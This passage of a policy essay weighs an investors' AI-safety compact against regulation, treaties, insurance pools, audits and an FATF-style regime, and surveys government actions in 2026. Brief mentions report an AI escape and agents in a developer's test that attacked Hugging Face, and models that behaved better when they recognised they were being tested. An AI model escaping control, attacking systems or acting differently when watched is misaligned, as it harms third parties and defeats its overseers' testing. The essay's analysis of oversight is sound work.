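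Describing climate change as a financial risk also failed to protect the climate groups from politicians. In 2020 BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, told companies that "climate risk is investment risk". Texas still blacklisted the firm under a 2021 law against companies that the state considered hostile to fossil fuels. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how BlackRock regained the favour of the state's Republican leaders. Texas took it off the blacklist in 2025. The firm has since given $30 million to train electricians, and is investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them.

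State officials who welcomed BlackRock for building data centres would presumably notice if pension funds began to withhold money from the companies that use them. A compact might find more allies than the climate groups did, because worry about AI is less partisan than worry about climate change. But opponents could say that the compact helps China or puts local jobs at risk, without having to prove that it broke any law.

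Investors can reduce the danger by leaving each fund to make its own decision. An independent body could publish a safety standard and a list of developers that meet it, and each fund could decide how to use the list without promising the others anything. Members could also ask the Justice Department for its opinion in advance. Deciding separately would be legally safer but would give up the joint commitment on which Friedman relies.

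Funds have much more freedom to act together when they are asking for legislation. In a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against competing trucking companies, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint lobbying of the government, even when the lobbyists hope to weaken a competitor. Fifty pension funds could therefore ask Congress to make safety audits compulsory with far less legal risk than if they agreed to demand the audits directly from companies.

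## Asset owners compared with treaties and regulation

Lobbying Congress for a law makes sense only if the law would do more than the funds could do themselves. Friedman writes that the political conditions do not exist for an "AI Bretton Woods", a reference to the 1944 conference that set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. This is a reason not to expect a treaty soon, but it has little bearing on what one government can require of companies that operate or sell on its territory. The table therefore compares the compact with both national regulation and a treaty.

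| | Capital compact | National regulation | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Members, and developers that take their money | Every developer that operates or sells in the territory | States that ratify it, and developers through those states' laws |
| Who can leave | Any member, and any developer that finds other money | A developer that gives up the market; a legislature can also repeal the law | Usually any state, after giving notice |
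| How breaches come to light | Audits and asset managers' reports | Compulsory requests for documents, tests, whistleblowers | Reports by states, sometimes inspections |
| Penalty | More expensive capital | Fines or loss of the market | Often none, sometimes trade restrictions or sanctions |
| How fast it starts | Months to agree, then whenever a developer next raises money | Usually years | Years, sometimes decades |
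| Military and state projects | Almost out of reach | Usually exempt | Covered if states agree |

### What it costs a developer to refuse

A developer that dislikes the compact can look for money elsewhere, and Anthropic's listing suggests that a popular developer will find it. To avoid complying with a country's law, a developer has to break it or give up its customers there. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but it still has to meet the duties in the AI Act. The compact might never affect Meta, which can pay for AI from its advertising profits.

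But legislatures can weaken their own laws. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed some of its rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, are delayed until December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk, already apply.

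The largest possible fines exceed what the compact could probably cost a big developer. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). At Meta's recent revenue of $64.6 billion a quarter, 3% of a year's turnover is about $7.8 billion. By the earlier estimate, a developer worth $1 trillion would lose about $3.8 billion of market value if all of the 100 largest asset owners refused to hold its shares. This comparison overstates the effect of the law, since regulators rarely impose the maximum. A young developer with sales of $2 billion a year and a need to raise $20 billion faces a fine of at most $60 million, and would worry much more about a group of funds withdrawing from its next private round.

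The compact should be faster than regulation because funds don't have to wait for a parliament. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. But companies may not act quickly on what funds demand. In October 2026 New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office oversees the investments of the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to delay its listing until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development (Insurance Journal's *NYC Comptroller Levine Urges Anthropic to Pause US IPO* (2026)). The shares began trading about five weeks later.

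Governments can also move quickly when they want to. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. It needed neither a treaty nor China's consent. The United States acted to stay ahead of China, but it could use similar powers to deny chips to a developer that refused a safety test, and the developer couldn't easily replace them.

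Neither the compact nor most regulation covers armed forces. The AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and a state laboratory has no shares for a fund to sell. Oliver Meier argues in the European Leadership Network's *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (2026) that AI companies will probably not help to tackle dangers such as nuclear war, so governments and international organisations must impose the rules. He is right that they have the authority, but governments also buy military AI. Each would be restricting its own armed forces, and will hesitate to do that unless its rivals do too. A treaty therefore has its clearest advantage over a compact in military AI.

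### What pooled insurance data can measure

Rules work only if someone can tell who has broken them. Friedman's model for collecting that evidence is ISO, a data pool that insurers formed by combining the bureaus that had gathered data for pricing insurance.

Suppose each of 200 insurers covers 500 bakeries, and one bakery in 200 has a serious fire each year. Each insurer expects two or three fires a year but may by chance have none or five, so it cannot tell whether its prices are right. If all 200 send their records to one office, the office has records of about 500 fires a year, and chance typically changes that total by only 4% or 5%. The office can then calculate the average cost of fires per bakery, by region or type of building, and give every insurer the figure without revealing whose customers had the fires.

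Under a traditional actuarial rule, an insurer needs 1,082 claims before it relies fully on its own data. With that many, the observed number will be within 5% of the expected number nine times out of ten. In this example the pool has enough claims after about two years, whereas a single insurer would need more than four centuries.

The method needs many past losses from separate events, which extinction cannot provide. Pooling the records of a hundred funds would add no data on extinction, and even a catastrophe with survivors would be one event that hit all the funds at once. A short record without disasters is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If AI had carried a 50% chance of catastrophe in each of the four years since ChatGPT's release, the world would still have had a 6% chance of avoiding one. Showing from experience alone that the yearly risk is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence,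 would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Even then the record would be biased, because survivors always count zero extinctions, however large the risk was.

Friedman's members also lack the kind of information that made the insurers' pool useful. Each insurer had files on the claims it had paid. A pension fund knows how much it has invested in an AI developer, but only the developer knows what went wrong in its tests. A safety pool would do better to collect reports of near misses from developers, as NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots since 1976. It would include, for example, the escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Such reports are useful as long as the near misses resemble the disaster people fear, which is more certain for aircraft than for AI.

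Insurers estimate losses from the rarest disasters with computer models rather than past claims. They used these models much more after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992. For hurricanes, the models simulate thousands of storms and estimate the damage to each building. They work because engineers understand how wind damages buildings, but AI researchers have no comparable understanding of how AI could cause a disaster.

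### What safety audits can measure

Without loss records, investors would have to rely on audits. In 2026 an auditor can test whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or help a novice with some of the steps towards a biological weapon. An auditor can also have experts try to get round the model's safeguards, watch how the model behaves in staged situations where it could deceive its operators, and check whether the company followed its own procedures.

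Developers still do much of this testing themselves. Outside testers include the British government's AI Security Institute, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research. These testers usually need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. Accounting firms can check whether a company follows its written procedures, but unlike in a financial audit, they have no agreed standard for judging whether a model is safe.

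Tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails might still succeed with better tools or instructions. Apollo Research and OpenAI also reported in 2025 that some models misbehaved less when they recognised they were being tested.

### Insurers are limiting their cover

An insurer that had to pay for AI accidents would have its own reason to inspect developers. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, argues that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government, but reports that some of the largest want to avoid the risk. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked US state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from standard liability policies. WR Berkley's wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG says it has no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

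In January 2026 ISO, now owned by Verisk, published standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One version excludes bodily injury as well as defamation and similar harms, while a narrower one still covers physical harm. Both are optional, so some policies now exclude AI losses and others don't. ISO, Friedman's model institution, has thus helped insurers avoid AI risk as well as measure risks.

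Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon explains why insurers want to avoid this risk. They could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but they can't price a fault in a widely used model that triggers thousands of claims at once. Because such losses are correlated, neither insurers nor universal owners can diversify them away. This supports Friedman's view of the danger, but not his choice of precedent.

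Insurers also need to know who would be liable. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* notes that the United States has not settled how to handle liability for frontier AI. Some people in government and industry oppose shielding developers from liability because the threat of lawsuits makes developers manage their risks. This threat works for accidents that leave someone able to sue and a company able to pay. For more severe accidents, neither liability nor insurance gives a developer much additional reason to be careful.

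### How well treaties work

Treaties deserve as much scepticism as investor campaigns. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) found 224 studies that had measured treaties' effects statistically, and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime matters and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve these weaker treaties.

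The review is limited because states choose which treaties to join, so the studies it combines rely on estimates of what each state would have done otherwise. An average is also a poor guide to the effect of an unusually strict treaty. But the result resembles the record of investor campaigns, in which companies signed up to distant climate targets more readily than they cut emissions. Both compacts and treaties would probably disappoint if they carried no real penalty.

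The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known success. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. It came into force within 16 months, every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive. Developing countries received ten extra years and money to help them comply. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.

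Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, although countries claimed to produce almost none. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

Nuclear inspectors have a harder task. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency seals containers, installs cameras and compares each country's accounts of its nuclear material with what inspectors find. It aims to notice if a country diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb.

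These checks work best at sites that a government has declared. Iraq secretly worked on a nuclear bomb in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The agency has since offered an agreement with wider inspection powers, but each state decides whether to accept it. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium accounts. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

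Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Alliances and cost explain part of the difference. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) found that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also reduced proliferation, even after they adjusted for states with little interest in the bomb being more likely to join.

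AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but like nuclear weapons it has military value and no safe substitute. Training the most capable models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and count. They could not tell from outside what the chips were computing, though, and copying a finished model is far easier than stealing plutonium. An AI treaty would therefore need inspectors with access to developers' records, and a trade penalty as costly as the one in the Montreal Protocol. The most obvious penalty would be cutting off the supply of advanced chips.

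The Carnegie Endowment paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) doubts that governments can negotiate treaties on many AI issues in the short or medium term. It expects a "regime complex" instead, a patchwork of overlapping institutions like the one for climate change. The paper counts the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero as part of the climate patchwork, though Friedman calls the alliance a failure. An investors' compact could be part of a similar patchwork for AI, so funds and governments need not be rivals. A weakness of patchworks is that a country that dislikes one institution can turn to another or set up its own.

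### Copying the Financial Action Task Force

Governments could also use the financial system to enforce their own rules. In *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, Wagman (2026) wants to model AI governance on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose risk group she once chaired. The G7 governments created the FATF without a treaty in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members agree on standards, send experts to assess how well each country applies them, and publish lists of the countries that fall short. Banks then check customers from those countries more carefully, charge them more or turn them away.

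Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that a country on the FATF's gray list, the milder of its two lists, loses capital inflows worth 7.6% of its GDP on average. A country can't replace the world's banks the way a company can replace one pension fund with another investor.

Wagman thinks nuclear arms control is the wrong comparison, because states ran the weapons programmes at identifiable sites, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. She would turn norms that most governments already share into criteria about results, since rules about technical methods would be out of date within months. Panels of public and private experts would then assess companies and states. Those that complied would gain "trust, market access, and cooperation", and the rest would face rising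 costs.

She does not spell out that non-compliance would mean losing access to finance, but this sanction gives the FATF its force, and an AI version could use it too. If a country refused to let anyone test its most advanced models, regulators elsewhere could require banks and funds to make extra checks before financing its developers.

Such a system would be a hybrid of regulation and Friedman's compact, in which governments choose the standard and investors withhold the money. It would solve several of the compact's problems. The nurse's pension fund would not lose deals to a less careful fund in the same country, because both would have to follow the same rule. Funds that obeyed a legal requirement would face much less risk under competition law than funds that made a private agreement. Governments would also have to answer for the standard, which would partly meet the objection that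 nobody elected the trustees.

A regime modeled on the FATF would be weakest against the United States and China, which are home to nearly all frontier developers and have never been on the FATF's lists. Wagman accepts that an understanding between the two countries is essential. A military laboratory with a government budget would also have little need for foreign banks.

The FATF's progress has also been slow. It published its first blacklist in 2000, eleven years after it began. Most countries now have laws against money laundering, but the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. A similar body for AI could lead governments to adopt the right laws without making the models much safer.

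### What governments had done by December 2026

In December, governments still had no treaty limiting the most capable models, but they and the AI companies had done a good deal since Friedman's article appeared in May.

| Measure | Binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Yes | Regulators have sent formal requests for information |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 |
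| White House accord | No | Companies have agreed dates for their first steps |
| US–China dialogue | No | Talks and a planned channel for alerts |
| Common limits proposed by developers | No | Nobody has set a limit |

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Office sent developers of general-purpose models the first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. (In EU law, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from the most capable models, not a risk that investors cannot diversify away.) Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's approach had been very cooperative before August. No fine appears to have followed so far.

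Enforcement could be slow. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Procedural rules still in draft in October would give the office five years to impose a fine, and each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the market, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a developer's own test.

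Legislators act more readily against harms that people can already see. An EU ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But as Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* pointed out, no major jurisdiction had banned research into general AI, either because the threat did not seem immediate or because the research might move elsewhere.

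American states have passed binding laws too. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California has had a similar law since January 2026, also with fines of up to $1 million. These fines are trivial to a company the size of Anthropic, so the laws will work mainly by making information public, which investors could then use. An Illinois law, in force since January 2026, bans employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers, but it does not address catastrophic risk.

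The vice president said the federal government prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An executive order signed the same day directs agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The order places no duties on companies and contains no penalties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

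The companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

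The accord therefore already includes the independent audits that Friedman wanted investors to secure, and every major American frontier developer has agreed to them without any fund withholding money. But each company hires its own auditor, as Vale did before the Brumadinho disaster, and the accord does not penalise a company that ignores the findings. Arnold & Porter suggests that such commitments can in time shape what courts and others regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If so, the accord could gain some legal force through lawsuits.

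Congress may still go further. Competing bills looked unlikely to advance soon when the Mondaq article appeared, but Democrats then won both houses in November. Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development and can veto a bill, so a binding federal law would probably need support from both parties.

Governments have talked more than they have agreed. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, and the two countries agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

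After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of this promise, one requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" and the other only in launching a "major military operation". The second version is much weaker, because a drone can kill people without anyone launching a major operation. China's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but gives no details. A promise in this form has no inspectors and no penalty, but it does concern military AI, which no pension fund could have put on the agenda.

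Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for a global "technology stability" body to help oversee AI (Platt and Dobby, 2026, *Carney Calls for Global Tech Body to Boost AI Guardrails*).

Friedman was right that the leading powers would not soon agree on binding rules. But the EU can already compel a developer to answer questions, which no investors' compact has done. A more defensible version of his premise is that binding rules do not yet cover internal testing, military AI or much of what American developers do at home.

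### When the companies themselves ask for limits

Some developers now say they want the industry to slow down. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for industry and government to pace the development of frontier AI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support (The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*). But the same article reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for when a model warrants caution, then moved them under competitive pressure. Commitments that companies can change on their own therefore offer weak protection.

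In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that no developer would cross until researchers could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He would base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki specified neither the first limit nor a date, according to do Rosario (2026) in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*.

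An auditor could check a model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text, without waiting for a disaster, provided that every model was tested on the same secret text. However, two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how safely they behave. Competing developers that agreed among themselves to restrict what they build would face more antitrust risk than investors would. A law requiring those limits would reduce that risk and also bind developers that had refused to agree.

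Until such a law exists, lenders could write some of these promises into their loan contracts, as they could with audits, and demand early repayment if a developer exceeds an agreed limit. The developer would then have a legal obligation to its lenders to keep those promises.
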